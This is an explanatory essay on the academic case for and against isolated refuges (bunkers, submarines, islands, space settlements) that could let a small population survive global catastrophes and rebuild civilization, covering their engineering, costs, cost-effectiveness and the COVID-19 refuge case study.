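# The case for isolated refuges to survive global catastrophes

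## The argument and what counts as a refuge

In the study of global catastrophes, a refuge is a place designed to make the people inside especially likely to survive a worldwide disaster and then help civilization recover. A global catastrophe is an event that severely harms human civilization across most or all of the world, whether or not it kills everyone. The usual examples are nuclear war, a large asteroid impact and an engineered plague. Ordinary bomb shelters are meant to save as many lives as possible for weeks or months, whereas a refuge might hold only about a hundred people, perhaps for decades, so that a human population would remain if everyone else died.

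Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, argued that isolated refuges could keep some people alive through many global catastrophes and enable them to rebuild. Seth Baum is a geographer and the executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). The paper appeared online in April 2015 and in the September volume of *Futures*, in a special issue on confronting catastrophic threats to humanity. Baum and Tonn (2015), in *Introduction*, their editorial to that issue, complained that researchers had written a good deal about how likely and how bad these threats are but much less about what to do. David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra each had a second paper in the issue, one on feeding everyone after agriculture fails and the other on enlarging the ice caps to steady the climate. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges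 help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, made the main case against refuges in the same issue, doubting that they would help in most of the disasters people worry about.

### Why a handful of survivors could matter so much

In a world of eight billion people, a catastrophe that kills 99% of them leaves 80 million alive. One that kills everybody causes only about one percent more deaths. The philosopher Derek Parfit and the astronomer Carl Sagan both thought this count badly understates the difference, because extinction also prevents the lives of everyone who would have been born later. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, repeats Sagan's reasoning that if humanity lasts some ten million years, about the average for a successful mammal species, trillions of people may be yet to come.

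Some philosophers reject this argument because they hold that only people who actually exist matter morally. On that view, a refuge only saves its own residents, at great expense. Jebari calls this a minority position and adds that people unsure which moral theory is right should give some weight to the others. GCRI points out that a catastrophe with survivors can still do permanent damage if they never get back to where civilization was heading. Survival alone is therefore not enough for the argument, which is why the definition of a refuge includes recovery.

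### Where the proposal came from

Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) is mostly about the cost of preventing an extinction-level asteroid impact. In a passage that Beckstead quotes, Matheny also says that refuges on Earth might be more cost-effective than refuges in space, and that as far as he knew, nobody had yet built a refuge that was remote, permanently occupied and able to produce its own food.

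The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason to think such a place could make a difference. *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson 2007) starts from the observation that deaths in wars roughly follow a power law, meaning that very large events are rare but not nearly as rare as one might hope. The number of people who survive the largest disasters depends on how much people differ in their ability to withstand them. If they hardly differ, a disaster leaves either a great many people or nobody, and a refuge is pointless because almost no disaster leaves humanity on the border between survival and extinction. If they differ a lot, because of distance, stockpiles or health, the number of survivors shrinks gradually as disasters get worse. In Hanson's formula for this second case, the yearly chance that fewer than *s* people remain is proportional to *s*^α, with α about 0.41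 for war deaths. Halving the number of survivors that humanity needs then cuts the chance of extinction by about a quarter.

In Hanson's worked case, the yearly chance of an event that kills everyone is below one in three million, while the chance of one that leaves fewer than a hundred people, his minimum for recovery, is one in 500,000. On those figures, at least five sixths of the extinction risk comes from events that leave some survivors, but too few to recover. A refuge would make up that shortfall. But the curve behind these figures extends far beyond any war on record, and Hanson himself called the analysis very crude.

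When engineers cannot foresee every way a plant might fail, they add barriers that work whatever the cause. Jebari, a philosopher in Stockholm, applied this principle to extinction, proposing underground refuges as a barrier against events nobody has thought of yet.

### The argument in four premises

Beckstead describes building a refuge as a bet on three things at once. With the ethical premise in front, the argument runs:

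1. The human future is so valuable that a small cut in the chance of losing it is worth a large expense.
2. A global catastrophe will occur.
3. The people in the refuge will survive it.
4. They will then have advantages that let them help civilization recover when people outside could not do so without them.

The fourth premise compares what would happen with the refuge to what would happen without it. If a million farmers in the Southern Hemisphere would have rebuilt anyway, the refuge has added nothing to the long-term future, even if its residents survived in good condition.

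Write *C* for a catastrophe during the refuge's working life, *S* for the survival of the people in it, and *R* for a recovery that would have failed without them. The refuge then lowers the chance of permanent collapse by

P(*C*) × P(*S* given *C*) × P(*R* given *C* and *S*).

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe over a century, the refuge has a 50% chance of surviving it, and in 2% of the cases where the refuge survives, civilization recovers only because of the people inside. The chance that the refuge makes this difference is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. If the refuge holds 150 people and costs $10 billion over the century, it saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 150 = 7.5 residents in expectation, assuming all of them would otherwise have died. That is about $1.3 billion per life, far more than any health ministry would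 pay. But if a trillion people will live in the future should civilization recover, a 0.001 increase in the chance of recovery is worth a billion of those lives in expectation, at $10 each.

This is what Beckstead means by saying that refuges have a high cost per life saved and possibly a very low cost per future generation allowed to exist. But when a trillion future lives are counted, almost any measure that affects extinction risk looks cheap. Even if the 2% were 0.02%, refuges would cost only $1,000 per future life. The useful comparison is therefore with other ways to spend the $10 billion, and Baum and Tonn note that the refuges paper does not make that comparison. Beckstead conjectures that ordinary work on biosecurity and nuclear security would do more, though he says he has not argued this in detail.

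A refuge also provides no protection until it is finished. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) gives an example for settlements in space. If there is a 1% chance over a century of losing everyone on Earth, and a settlement would survive in 90% of such cases, the gain appears to be 0.90 percentage points. If the settlement needs 30 years before it can support itself, the gain drops to 0.63 percentage points. The same delay would reduce the benefit of the hypothetical refuge above from ten basis points to about seven.

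### Ten qualities, not all compatible

Baum and colleagues list ten qualities that would make a refuge more likely to succeed. The table gives the purpose of each quality and the closest feature in Jebari's design from the year before. That design is concrete enough to show what the qualities would mean in practice.

| Quality | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Keeps the catastrophe and its aftermath out | An underground site far from cities and military bases |
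| Secrecy | Protects the refuge from outsiders after the catastrophe | A location that remains a state secret |
| Self-sufficiency | Keeps an isolated refuge running | Hydroponic crops, fish tanks, a small nuclear reactor |
| Continuous population | Puts people inside before a catastrophe nobody predicted | Residents who take turns of a year or so |
| Accessibility | Lets people who are not yet inside get in | Very little: newcomers first spend weeks in quarantine |
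| Desirability | Makes people want to live there | Modest pay and room for families |
| Pleasantness | Helps residents enjoy their time | Gardens, exercise, ample space |
| Monitoring | Helps residents plan, and decide when to leave | A temporary lock that a stock-market crash could trigger |
| Founder population | Provides enough people to repopulate the world | About 150 people, mostly aged 18 to 40, plus frozen fertilized eggs |
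| Resources for civilization | Helps the survivors rebuild | Solar cells, manufacturing equipment, manuals, databases |

Secrecy conflicts with accessibility, because people can't flee to a refuge they have never heard of. It also conflicts with keeping the refuge continuously populated. Jebari doubts that anyone would agree to spend a whole life underground, so he would draft residents at random, as American courts draft jurors, and replace them every year or so. After thirty years, some 4,500 former residents would know the refuge's location, which is meant to be a state secret.

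Rotation also weakens isolation, because the refuge has to open for every change of crew. Jebari's main reason for keeping people inside permanently is that someone could carry in a microbe with a long incubation period before anyone knew there was an epidemic. His quarantine for newcomers deals with that, but it would probably leave latecomers outside in an actual emergency. The choice of site also involves a tradeoff, because survivors who emerge will want good soil, surface water and a mild climate, and Jebari concedes that such places are rarely far from other people.

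### Surface-independence

Baum and colleagues settle some of these conflicts by ranking isolation very high. Their gold standard is surface-independence, meaning that the refuge sustains itself without any exchange with Earth's surface, whether it lies underground, under water or in space. They argue that complete separation offers the most protection against both the catastrophe and other survivors, who may be desperate, armed or infected.

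A mine full of tinned food fails this strict standard if it draws its air from the surface. A US nuclear submarine with a crew of over a hundred can stay underwater for more than 90 days, so it is surface-independent for a limited time. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* acknowledges that islands only partly meet the standard, since ships and aircraft can still reach them, but suggests that a remote island with underground or underwater shelters could be a better refuge than a mainland bunker in some catastrophes. Stricter separation also makes it harder to supply food, shed heat and pay for the refuge.

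Baum has since studied much looser arrangements. *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2022) reports a case study he wrote with the geographer Vanessa Adams, which counts China and Western Australia as successful refuges for the first two years of COVID-19. They conclude that a refuge may not need geographic isolation. The case study is decent evidence about pandemics in which governments keep functioning, but it provides little evidence about a winter caused by soot or a plague that kills most of the people it infects.

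### Could a hundred people rebuild?

Hanson's figure of a hundred survivors is an explicit assumption, based on genetic studies suggesting that groups of about seventy people founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas. These precedents are encouraging but biased, because founding groups that died out left no descendants for geneticists to study. The founders also already knew how to live off the land they found. Hanson mentions a much higher estimate as well, that a functioning sexual species needs at least about ten thousand members, and he adds that survivors scattered across the planet might have to number many thousands. For a hundred to be enough, they must live close together in a healthy environment, with supplies for the transition.

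Hanson argues that people are productive today because very many of them specialize and their tools and skills fit together. A nuclear engineer's training, for example, may be worth millions in a rich country and nothing in a poor one. A hundred survivors could not support an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one, so they might have to begin with hunting and gathering, farm once there were enough of them, and return to industry only much later. Modern machines would soon break down with nobody to make the parts, and books would describe techniques that nobody could use. Hanson would therefore stock a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with the tools they find useful, and rotate them in from a protected region where they keep their skills fresh.

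Hanson expects survivors to return to present population and productivity within twenty thousand years once they can grow as fast as early farmers did, doubling about every thousand years. By his own figures, hunter-gatherers took a quarter of a million years to double. He argues that, compared with extinction, it hardly matters whether recovery takes one thousand years or a hundred thousand.

Jebari, by contrast, would stock a refuge with solar cells, manufacturing plants, habitation modules, practical manuals and databases holding as much of science and culture as possible. He worries that earlier generations have already burned the easily reached coal and oil, so a second industrial revolution could not follow the path of the first. Hanson thinks depletion would probably matter little, because growth rates do not seem to depend much on natural resources. Baum and colleagues' list of seeds,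 tools and libraries is closer to Jebari's.

What is worth storing depends largely on how fast the founders multiply. If they double every thousand years, 150 people need almost thirteen thousand years to become a million, and no library lasts that long unless people copy it. If they keep enough farming and medicine to grow by 1% a year, they reach a million in about nine hundred years, and durable books seem worth storing. Seeds and hand tools are useful in both cases. Solar cells last a generation or so, which gives the founders time to learn to do without them. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), a model of civilizations that collapse and recover, assumes that preserved knowledge and resources directly increase the share of civilization that recovers. Hanson's objection applies to that assumption, because a stockpile's value depends on how many people are left to use it.

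Beckstead makes a different objection, that Hanson pictures the refuge's residents as the only people left. In most collapses that Beckstead considers realistic, more than one person in ten thousand survives, which today would mean more than 800,000 people. They would include many farmers and hunters, and very likely many of the hundred or more largely uncontacted peoples who already live without modern technology. A refuge full of hunter-gatherers would duplicate skills that other survivors already had. Engineers and scientists would be harder to replace, and Beckstead allows that this could matter if, as the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues, advanced technology arose from a particular scientific culture that might never have appeared anywhere else. But Hanson expects engineers to be the least useful people in a group of a hundred.

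Beckstead considers coordination the most promising benefit of a refuge. It might be the only place where people, food, tools and the right skills were together and already organized, while everyone else was scattered. Hanson suggests isolating volunteers near a prototype refuge for long periods to see whether they can return to a simple way of life that lasts.

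## Food, heat and cost in a sealed refuge

Residents of a sealed refuge need food, breathable air and cooling, perhaps for decades. Baum and colleagues examine three problems that surface-independence creates: supplying food, removing heat underground, and paying for refuges in space. Food and heat are closely linked because nearly all the electricity used to grow food inside a sealed refuge becomes heat.

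### Stockpiles, crops and synthetic food

Baum and colleagues warn that a stockpile could take up much of a refuge's space, but this depends on what people store. Turchin and Green (2017), in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, put NASA rations at 1.7 kg per person per day, compared with 600 grams of dry rice, which supplies 2,100 kilocalories. A hundred people living on rice would eat about 660 tonnes in thirty years, which would fit in a cube ten metres on a side. On NASA rations they would need almost 1,900 tonnes. People can't stay healthy on rice alone, though, and many of the fats and vitamins they would also need spoil much sooner than rice. Residents who relied on a stockpile would also have to leave by the time it ran out.

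Crops remove that deadline, and they improve the air by absorbing carbon dioxide and releasing oxygen. But growing them in sunlight requires greenhouses on the surface, and the refuge would then depend on the surface, so a sealed farm needs lamps. It also needs a lot of room. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* allows 50 square metres of crops per person, or 5,000 for a hundred people. Even in stacked trays only a metre apart, that farm takes up as much space as 180 years' worth of rice for the same hundred people.

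A farm can also fail quickly. In the same paper's example, 5,000 square metres of crops give off 22.5 tonnes of water vapour a day. If the equipment that condenses the vapour stops, the humidity rises from 60% to 80% in about seven minutes. If the whole crop were lost for 120 days, the refuge would have to replace 7.4 tonnes of dry food, so a refuge with a farm still needs a stockpile, as well as machinery to clean the air while the plants are dead.

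Experiments with closed habitats are somewhat encouraging, though none has come close to running for thirty years without spare parts. Lunar Palace 365, a Chinese trial with people living in a sealed habitat, recycled 98.2% of its materials over 370 days. *Life Support System for a Physically Isolated Underground Habitat* (Sribnik, Augusti and Glastris, 1990) describes a crewed test of an early underground habitat, which confirmed that its subsystems worked together. Biosphere 2, the sealed greenhouse complex in Arizona, however, lost oxygen to soil microbes and building materials, which its designers had not foreseen.

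Baum and colleagues' third option is chemical synthesis, which makes food from carbon dioxide, water and electricity without growing anything. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Making Food Without Using Plants or Animals* (2022) puts the share of electricity that ends up as food energy at 10 to 21% for glycerol, a common food additive. Like crops, the process improves air quality by absorbing carbon dioxide and producing oxygen.

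A related method uses electricity to split water and feeds the hydrogen to edible bacteria. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Hydrogen-Eating Microbes More Efficient than Algae* estimates that this method is 18% efficient, against 4% for algae grown under lamps. *Power-to-food* (García Martínez, Lazouski and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of turning carbon dioxide into food and found that hydrogen-fed bacteria and synthetic fats exceed 10% efficiency and can match the price of butter, egg or whey powder, while synthetic carbohydrates remain uncompetitive. Denkenberger co-wrote all three studies and the refuge paper, so the estimates are not independent of the proposal they support.

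Baum and colleagues concede that synthetic food may be less pleasant to eat. A tolerable diet would probably get most of its calories from bacteria and synthetic fat, with a garden for variety. At the efficiencies above, and the 1.8% that *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* assumes for crops, a garden supplying a tenth of the calories would use slightly more electricity than bacteria supplying the rest.

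### Why a sealed refuge overheats

A person who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day gives off about 120 watts of heat. *Heat/Humidity Tests of a Built-in-Place Refuge Alternative* (Homce, Yan and colleagues, 2017) describes how manufacturers test emergency shelters for trapped miners. They supply 117 watts of heat in place of each miner, plus 30 to 50 watts for the chemicals that absorb carbon dioxide, and run the test for 96 hours. Body heat alone can overheat these shelters. In one set of tests with mine air at 29.4°C, an air-supply system could keep only 12 miners cool enough in a chamber built for 30.

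Growing food adds far more heat than the people do. Lamps waste some of their electricity, leaves turn only a small share of the light into plant matter, and people can't eat the stalks. By a common rule of thumb, 1% of the electricity becomes food, so 100 watts of food takes 10 kilowatts of electricity. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) roughly supports this figure. Feeding the United States entirely on lamp-grown crops would take almost seven times the country's electricity production, or nearly 10 kilowatts per person, before any allowance for losses or temperature control. The more optimistic efficiency of 1.8% in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* gives 6.7 kilowatts per person.

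The table applies these rates to a hundred people eating 2,500 kilocalories a day. It adds 3 kilowatts per person for air, water, cooking, medicine and computers, and another 2.1 kilowatts per person for drying the air where there are crops. Both allowances come from *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, which assumes a settlement of a thousand people. A smaller refuge might need more per person.

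| Food supply | Electricity that becomes food | Power for food, per person | Total heat, 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | None needed | 0 | 0.31 MW |
| Hydrogen-fed bacteria | 18% | 0.7 kW | 0.37 MW |
| Algae under lamps | 4% | 3.0 kW | 0.60 MW |
| Crops under lamps | 1.8% | 6.7 kW | 1.2 MW |
| Crops under lamps | 1% | 12 kW | 1.7 MW |

The table lists body heat separately only in the stockpile row. In the other rows, the electricity figure already includes it, because some of the electricity used to make food becomes energy in the food, which residents then give off as heat. The table leaves out heat from the power plant. A conventional nuclear reactor produces about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, and the one in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* produces almost five, so putting a reactor inside the refuge would multiply the heat that has to be removed.

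Rock conducts heat poorly. For a roughly spherical cavern, the heat that the surrounding rock can carry away indefinitely is about

*Q* = 4π*ka*Δ*T*,

where *k* is the conductivity of the rock, *a* the radius of the cavern and Δ*T* the difference in temperature between its walls and the distant rock. With typical rock (3 watts per metre per degree), a radius of 20 metres and walls 15 degrees warmer than the rock, *Q* is about 11 kilowatts. That takes care of the body heat of a hundred people and almost nothing else. The rock absorbs more at first, about 30 kilowatts after a year, but this falls as it warms.

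A deeper refuge is harder to keep cool. Turchin and Green note that rock gets about 25°C hotter with each kilometre of depth and could be at 40°C or more a kilometre down. A refuge there would need heat pumps to stay habitable.

### Where the heat can go

Baum and colleagues propose sending the heat to the surface, into the surrounding rock or groundwater, or into ice. The surface is the easiest place, but pipes and cooling towers there would be exposed to the catastrophe and might reveal a secret location. They would also break the rule that the refuge exchanges nothing with the surface.

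Long pipes through the rock spread the heat over a much larger volume. In a refuge that has to run for thirty years, pipes 20 centimetres wide and 15 degrees warmer than the rock can shed about 45 watts per metre in average rock. The 1.2-megawatt farm would therefore need some 26 kilometres of pipe, and the bacteria about 8. Pipes within about a hundred metres of each other would have to be longer, because they would warm the same rock. US government agencies once considered rock as a heat sink for underground facilities with megawatt-scale reactors, but their test programme ended in severe structural failures caused by thermal stress and moisture getting into the rock.

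Flowing groundwater works much better because it carries the heat away. Cooling the farm would take about 28 litres a second, warmed by 10 degrees, and cooling the bacteria would take 9. Ice also absorbs a lot of heat as it melts. The farm would melt about 110,000 tonnes a year, roughly a cube 50 metres on a side, and the residents would have to drain or pump the water away. Turchin and Green add that ice moves and deforms, which makes it an awkward material for a refuge meant to last decades.

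Both remedies limit where a refuge can go. A site with plenty of cold flowing water could support a farm, while a dry site would favour stored or synthetic food. A refuge with Jebari's hydroponic crops and small reactor therefore needs a good heat sink, as well as good soil nearby for farming after the occupants leave.

### Submarines

A submarine has almost no problem getting rid of heat because it can draw cooling water from the sea around it, which Turchin and Green say averages about 6°C. A nuclear submarine also makes its own oxygen and fresh water and can move away from danger.

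A submarine refuge's weakness is supply on voyages longer than the usual three months or so. Turchin and Green suggest converting an American Ohio-class submarine, which has a crew of 155 and carries 24 missiles of 59 tonnes each. Replacing the missiles with 1,416 tonnes of supplies would provide for the crew for five years, at a generous 5 kg per person per day. They think a submarine could also go at most about five years without an overhaul in port, since hulls corrode, marine life grows on them and equipment breaks. Many submarines also remove carbon dioxide with chemicals that they cannot regenerate on board.

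Turchin and Green estimate that adding more women, seeds, books and survival equipment to existing submarine patrols would cost between $1 million and $100 million. They estimate that converting an old submarine would cost up to about $1 billion and that a new, purpose-built one would cost $2 billion. The last figure looks low, because they also quote $6 billion for one of the US Navy's new Columbia-class boats. In their table, a converted submarine can stay independent of the surface for only six months, far less than the five years used in their supply calculation. They put the chance that submarines would secure human survival at 1 to 10%, depending on the catastrophe.

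Submarines are the cheapest way to get people well away from the surface during a disaster that passes within a few years, because the boats and crews already exist. They don't help much if the surface stays deadly for decades.

### Adding refuges to space missions

Space would isolate a refuge most completely from Earth's surface, but it would be extremely expensive. Turchin and Green note that the International Space Station cost more than $100 billion and houses about six people, and they guess that a space refuge would start at over $1 trillion. Baum and colleagues therefore suggest "piggybacking" refuges on missions that governments or companies would fly anyway for science, politics or commerce, so that the refuge budget would cover only the extra parts.

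But those extra parts may be most of what makes a settlement a refuge. A research base can do everything its sponsors want while depending on regular deliveries from Earth. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* calculates that a settlement of a thousand people, growing by 1% a year, would need about 1.8 tonnes of new equipment per person each year. Making all of it locally would raise the settlement's electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts. The residents would also need to make medicines and electronics, and nobody knows whether people can have healthy children in low gravity. The paper gives no date for an independent settlement.

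Cheaper rockets make it easier to live off Earth, but they also weaken the short-term commercial incentive to manufacture anything there. Piggybacking might bring the first residents sooner without shortening the thirty years that the settlement in the paper's example needs to become independent.

The same paper gives a rule for choosing between a settlement and a cheaper measure on Earth. Let *p* be the probability of losing everyone on Earth if nothing more is done, *q* the chance that the settlement would then carry on, and *e* the share of such losses that the cheaper measure would prevent. Leaving other benefits aside, the settlement is worth its extra cost only if

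*Vp*(*q* − *e*) > extra cost,

where *V* is the value of avoiding the loss. If *q* is 0.9, *e* is 0.5 and the extra cost is a thousandth of *V*, then *p* has to exceed 0.25%. If *q* is only 0.6, *p* has to exceed 1%. Piggybacking adds scientific or commercial benefits to the left-hand side, so it can justify a settlement that would make a poor refuge. But if *q* is no higher than *e*, the case for the settlement rests entirely on those other benefits.

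### Construction prices

Commercial shelters are far cheaper. In 2014 the American company Vivos was building 1,000-person shelters for $6 million to $20 million each, or $6,000 to $20,000 per place, and selling places for $50,000. Shelters from Radius Engineering, another American company, cost $17,000 to $80,000 per person.

These prices buy much less than a surface-independent refuge. Vivos planned to stock a year of food, and Radius advertised protection for six months to five years. Beckstead found that government and private shelters generally hold no more than about a year's supply. Customers would live off stored supplies and would have to reach the shelter in time, whereas Baum and colleagues want people inside before a catastrophe happens.

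More recent estimates for a purpose-built bunker are much higher and very uncertain. An early estimate was $100 million to $300 million. A later one, based on the actual costs of similar projects, was $200 million to $20 billion, including about twenty years of operation. Much of the range depends on whether the site has reliable hydroelectric power or needs its own small reactor with complicated cooling. Protecting the air intakes from attackers could also be very expensive, as could maintenance done entirely from inside. Even this bunker would fail the strict test of surface-independence because it draws in outside air.

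### What a billion dollars would buy

These prices don't show whether a refuge is a good use of money. Baum and Tonn say the design problems have "potentially viable solutions", which is a claim about feasibility. A contributor to an online forum on charitable effectiveness has tried to estimate the value of refuges, but only for biological catastrophes.

The calculation starts from a forecasting tournament in which people with strong track records put the risk of biological extinction by 2100 at 0.01%, which scales to 0.00269% for the years 2031 to 2050. The contributor assumes that a bunker would halve this risk, a reduction of about 0.13 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and would cost $398 million. The result is a reduction of 0.338 basis points per billion dollars.

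The $398 million estimate is an odd choice for a bunker that might cost anything from $200 million to $20 billion. The contributor averaged the number of bunkers obtained per dollar, which gives the cheap outcomes a great deal of weight. The same distribution has a median cost of $2 billion and an average of about $10 billion. A donor who commits to finishing the bunker whatever it costs should use the average, which lowers the result to about 0.013 basis points per billion dollars. Halving the risk is also a generous assumption, because it requires the bunker to succeed in half the cases where humanity would otherwise die out, while Turchin and Green give their submarines at most a 10% chance of success.

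Even a score of 0.338 is unimpressive. It exceeds what the contributor took to be a conservative threshold for the funder Open Philanthropy, but *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund* uses a bar of 2.17 basis points per billion for work on existential risk, more than six times that score, and rates the climate fund itself at 0.640.

The contributor thinks the true value of a bunker is far lower still, partly because they believe the same forecasters overestimated the risk of extinction from nuclear war by a factor of a million, and so probably overestimated biological risks too. That is only an analogy, since a pathogen designed to kill everyone works very differently from a nuclear war.

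The other reason is that a new intelligent species might replace humanity. If such a species takes an average of 132 million years to appear and Earth stays habitable for another billion years, the chance that none appears is e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%. Accepting this estimate would cut the long-term value of preventing extinction by a factor of about two thousand. But the 132 million years is an assumption based on the time since the last mass extinction, and technological intelligence is only known to have evolved once. People who care specifically about humanity's future would also not accept another species as a replacement.

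The result is proportional to the assumed risk, and most of the disagreement is about that risk. Assuming a 0.1% chance of biological extinction over those twenty years, the result is about 12.6 basis points per billion dollars at the contributor's cost, well above the 2.17 bar. At the average cost of $10 billion, it is 0.5.

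## Which catastrophes a refuge could help against

Nuclear winter is the best documented of the many catastrophes that Baum and colleagues have in mind. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would block the sun, making the Earth cold and dark. Baum and Tonn mention that Baum's survey of responses to nuclear winter, in the same journal issue, includes refuges. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which Denkenberger co-founded, lists the refuge paper under nuclear winter, other sudden losses of sunlight, and pandemics.

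Beckstead collected the catastrophes proposed in seven well-known works on the subject and asked what a refuge would change in each case. He grouped the catastrophes into six classes.

| Class | Beckstead's examples | What a refuge would do |
|---|---|---|
| Overkill | Alien invasion, runaway AI, self-replicating nanomachines, physics disasters | Nothing, because the residents would die too |
| Underkill | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Nothing essential, because enough people and resources survive outside |
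| Lasting environmental damage | Climate change, gamma-ray bursts, supernovae | Little, because the damage outlasts the stay |
| Sole survivors | Engineered pandemics, cobalt bombs | Save humanity, if such an event is possible at all |
| Global food crisis | Supervolcanoes, asteroids, nuclear winter | Perhaps protect a food store from everyone else |
| Social collapse | Very bad pandemics or wars | Perhaps keep an organized group together |

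The underkill class partly corrects Hanson, who assumed that earthquakes follow a power law with no upper limit. Rock breaks before it can store enough strain for an earthquake much above magnitude 9.6. An earthquake of about that size struck Chile in 1960 and was nowhere near a global catastrophe.

Some of the other placements are open to argument. Turchin and Green describe a burst of cosmic rays from merging neutron stars that could deliver a hundred times the fatal dose of radiation at the surface and remain dangerous up to three kilometres down. A submarine built to dive that deep could protect its crew. But Turchin and Green cite a rate of one such extinction every 100 million years, or about a one-in-a-million chance per century, so this exception hardly affects the case for refuges.

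Beckstead also considers only one catastrophe at a time, because combinations are very unlikely if the events are independent. But often they won't be independent. A nuclear war could cause a famine, and either could stop governments from containing an epidemic. The second disaster could then kill the people who might have rebuilt after the first. Beckstead leaves these combinations for others to study, but including them would probably make the case for refuges stronger than his table of single events suggests.

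### Pandemics and cobalt bombs

Refuges would be most valuable if their residents were the only people to survive. Beckstead finds hardly any catastrophes that might cause this; the remaining candidates are engineered pandemics and cobalt bombs. Even an all-out nuclear war would leave many people alive at first. A 1979 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that such a war would kill 35 to 77% of Americans and 20 to 40% of Soviet citizens within thirty days. Hunger and disorder would then threaten the survivors.

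An ordinary pandemic would be unlikely to reach uncontacted peoples, because it spreads through contact and they have very little with outsiders. For a refuge's residents to be the only survivors, an attacker would have to infect all of these groups as well. Beckstead imagines someone flying over them with crop-dusting equipment, or designing a pathogen that travels through animals or the environment. He considers this extremely difficult but doesn't rule it out.

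A cobalt bomb is a nuclear weapon with a casing of ordinary cobalt, which the explosion would turn into radioactive cobalt-60. The physicist Leó Szilárd described the idea in 1950 and argued that it could kill everyone. Cobalt-60 has a half-life of 5.26 years, much longer than that of most fallout. Its radiation would fall by only 12% in the first year, the longest most existing food stores would last, but about fiftyfold over thirty years. A refuge with decades of food would therefore have an advantage over an ordinary shelter.

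But no country is publicly known to have built a cobalt bomb, and the one known British experiment with a related device failed. A 1950 analysis found it doubtful that the cobalt would absorb neutrons as intended, and unlikely that winds would spread it evenly enough to kill everyone. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Beckstead's at Oxford, reached a similar conclusion in unpublished work.

Jebari argues that refuges could help against disasters nobody has foreseen. Beckstead replies that these will probably resemble the known disasters, and that a refuge would make little difference in most of those because they kill too many people or too few, or do their damage through famine and social collapse. That assumption is a reasonable default, but it depends on how complete the list of known disasters was in 2015.

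### Shelters that already exist

Beckstead's second objection is that many people already live or work in places that would serve as refuges. Switzerland has about 300,000 communal bunkers, reportedly enough for its whole population, with food for four and a half months. At least nine countries have bunkers to keep a government running. Radius Engineering estimated that 10,000 people had access to its private shelters, and Vivos received about 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places. Turchin and Green guess that 35 to 70 nuclear submarines are at sea at any time.

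Most of these fall well short of what Baum and colleagues want. Government leaders might not reach their bunkers before the missiles landed, and the builders of Mount Weather, one of the main American sites, originally designed it for men only. The bunkers don't stay secret either. A journalist exposed the one that the US government had built for Congress under a hotel in West Virginia. Submarines are already isolated and occupied when a disaster begins, but Turchin and Green say they would serve as refuges "only incidentally", since few women serve on them and patrols last only months. The US Navy selected fifty women for its Ohio-class submarines in 2016, but they would be spread over too many crews to form a founder population.

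Uncontacted peoples are a much stronger substitute, because they have children, live in many places and need no supplies. They would very likely keep humanity going. It is less certain that they would ever build an industrial society, and Beckstead concedes that they may be less likely to do so than people from a well-stocked refuge. They are nearly as good as a refuge if, as Hanson thinks, a delay of a hundred thousand years is unimportant, but not if industry was a historical accident that might not recur.

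Refuge advocates can also accept that many people would survive elsewhere. Turchin and Green expect scattered, injured and unprepared people to do badly even if there are thousands of them, and they hope others would gather around a submarine crew with supplies and training. *Islands as refuges for surviving* makes a similar point about preserving culture. Beckstead grants that a refuge could help survivors coordinate in this way. But its residents would have to come out and deal with strangers, so a group that hides from everyone for thirty years would provide this help late, if at all. In a famine, hiding would itself be useful. There might be enough food for some people but not for all, and a secret store might be the only one that nobody raids or divides too thinly. Beckstead notes that an armed gang holding a grain elevator could achieve the same thing.

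### COVID-19 in China and Western Australia

*Pandemic Refuges* (2022), a case study by Baum and Adams, compared COVID-19 cases and deaths on 18 January 2022 in the ten most populous countries, ten island nations that earlier research had rated as promising refuges, and eight Australian states and territories. It then examined the two places with the lowest official case rates.

China had reported 9 cases and 0.4 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 19,553 cases and 255 deaths in the United States. Western Australia had 49 cases and 0.3 deaths, while the state of Victoria had 7,153 cases and 25 deaths. China's official count is surely too low, and a University of Washington model estimated about 1,358 cases per 100,000 there. Even on that estimate, only New Zealand did better among the countries compared.

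Neither China nor Western Australia is an island, and China has the longest land border in the world. Both kept trading. Mining makes up 47% of Western Australia's economy, and ore can leave a port without many people coming in. Baum and Adams therefore distinguish "open" refuges, which allow some exchange with the outside, from "closed" ones, which allow none. Unlike a closed refuge, an open one can send goods and perhaps vaccines to everyone else. Life inside can also be fairly normal. *Mobility data shows effectiveness of control strategies for COVID-19* reports that Western Australia kept its border controls for 697 days, and that the virus was not spreading within the state for most of that time.

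Then the Omicron variant arrived. In December 2021, more than two months before its border opened, Western Australia recorded the case believed to have started its main outbreak. Baum and Adams still count the policy as a success because most residents had been vaccinated by then. In China, a lockdown of Shanghai in the spring of 2022 was so strict that it caused food shortages. Baum and Adams conclude that open refuges may not work against a pathogen as infectious as Omicron. China gave up its policy that December, and the virus spread through the country within weeks.

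Baum and Adams chose the places with the lowest case rates, so their study shows that such a refuge is possible but not how often an attempt would fail. It also can't show how people would behave if the disease were much deadlier. Baum and Adams expect fear to make people more willing to accept isolation, but they add that a deadly outbreak inside could disable the staff who run the quarantine. They consider their evidence at most limited support for refuges against other catastrophes. *Pandemic Refuges*, GCRI's summary of the paper, makes the stronger claim that the refuge concept is politically viable and can protect people during global catastrophes.

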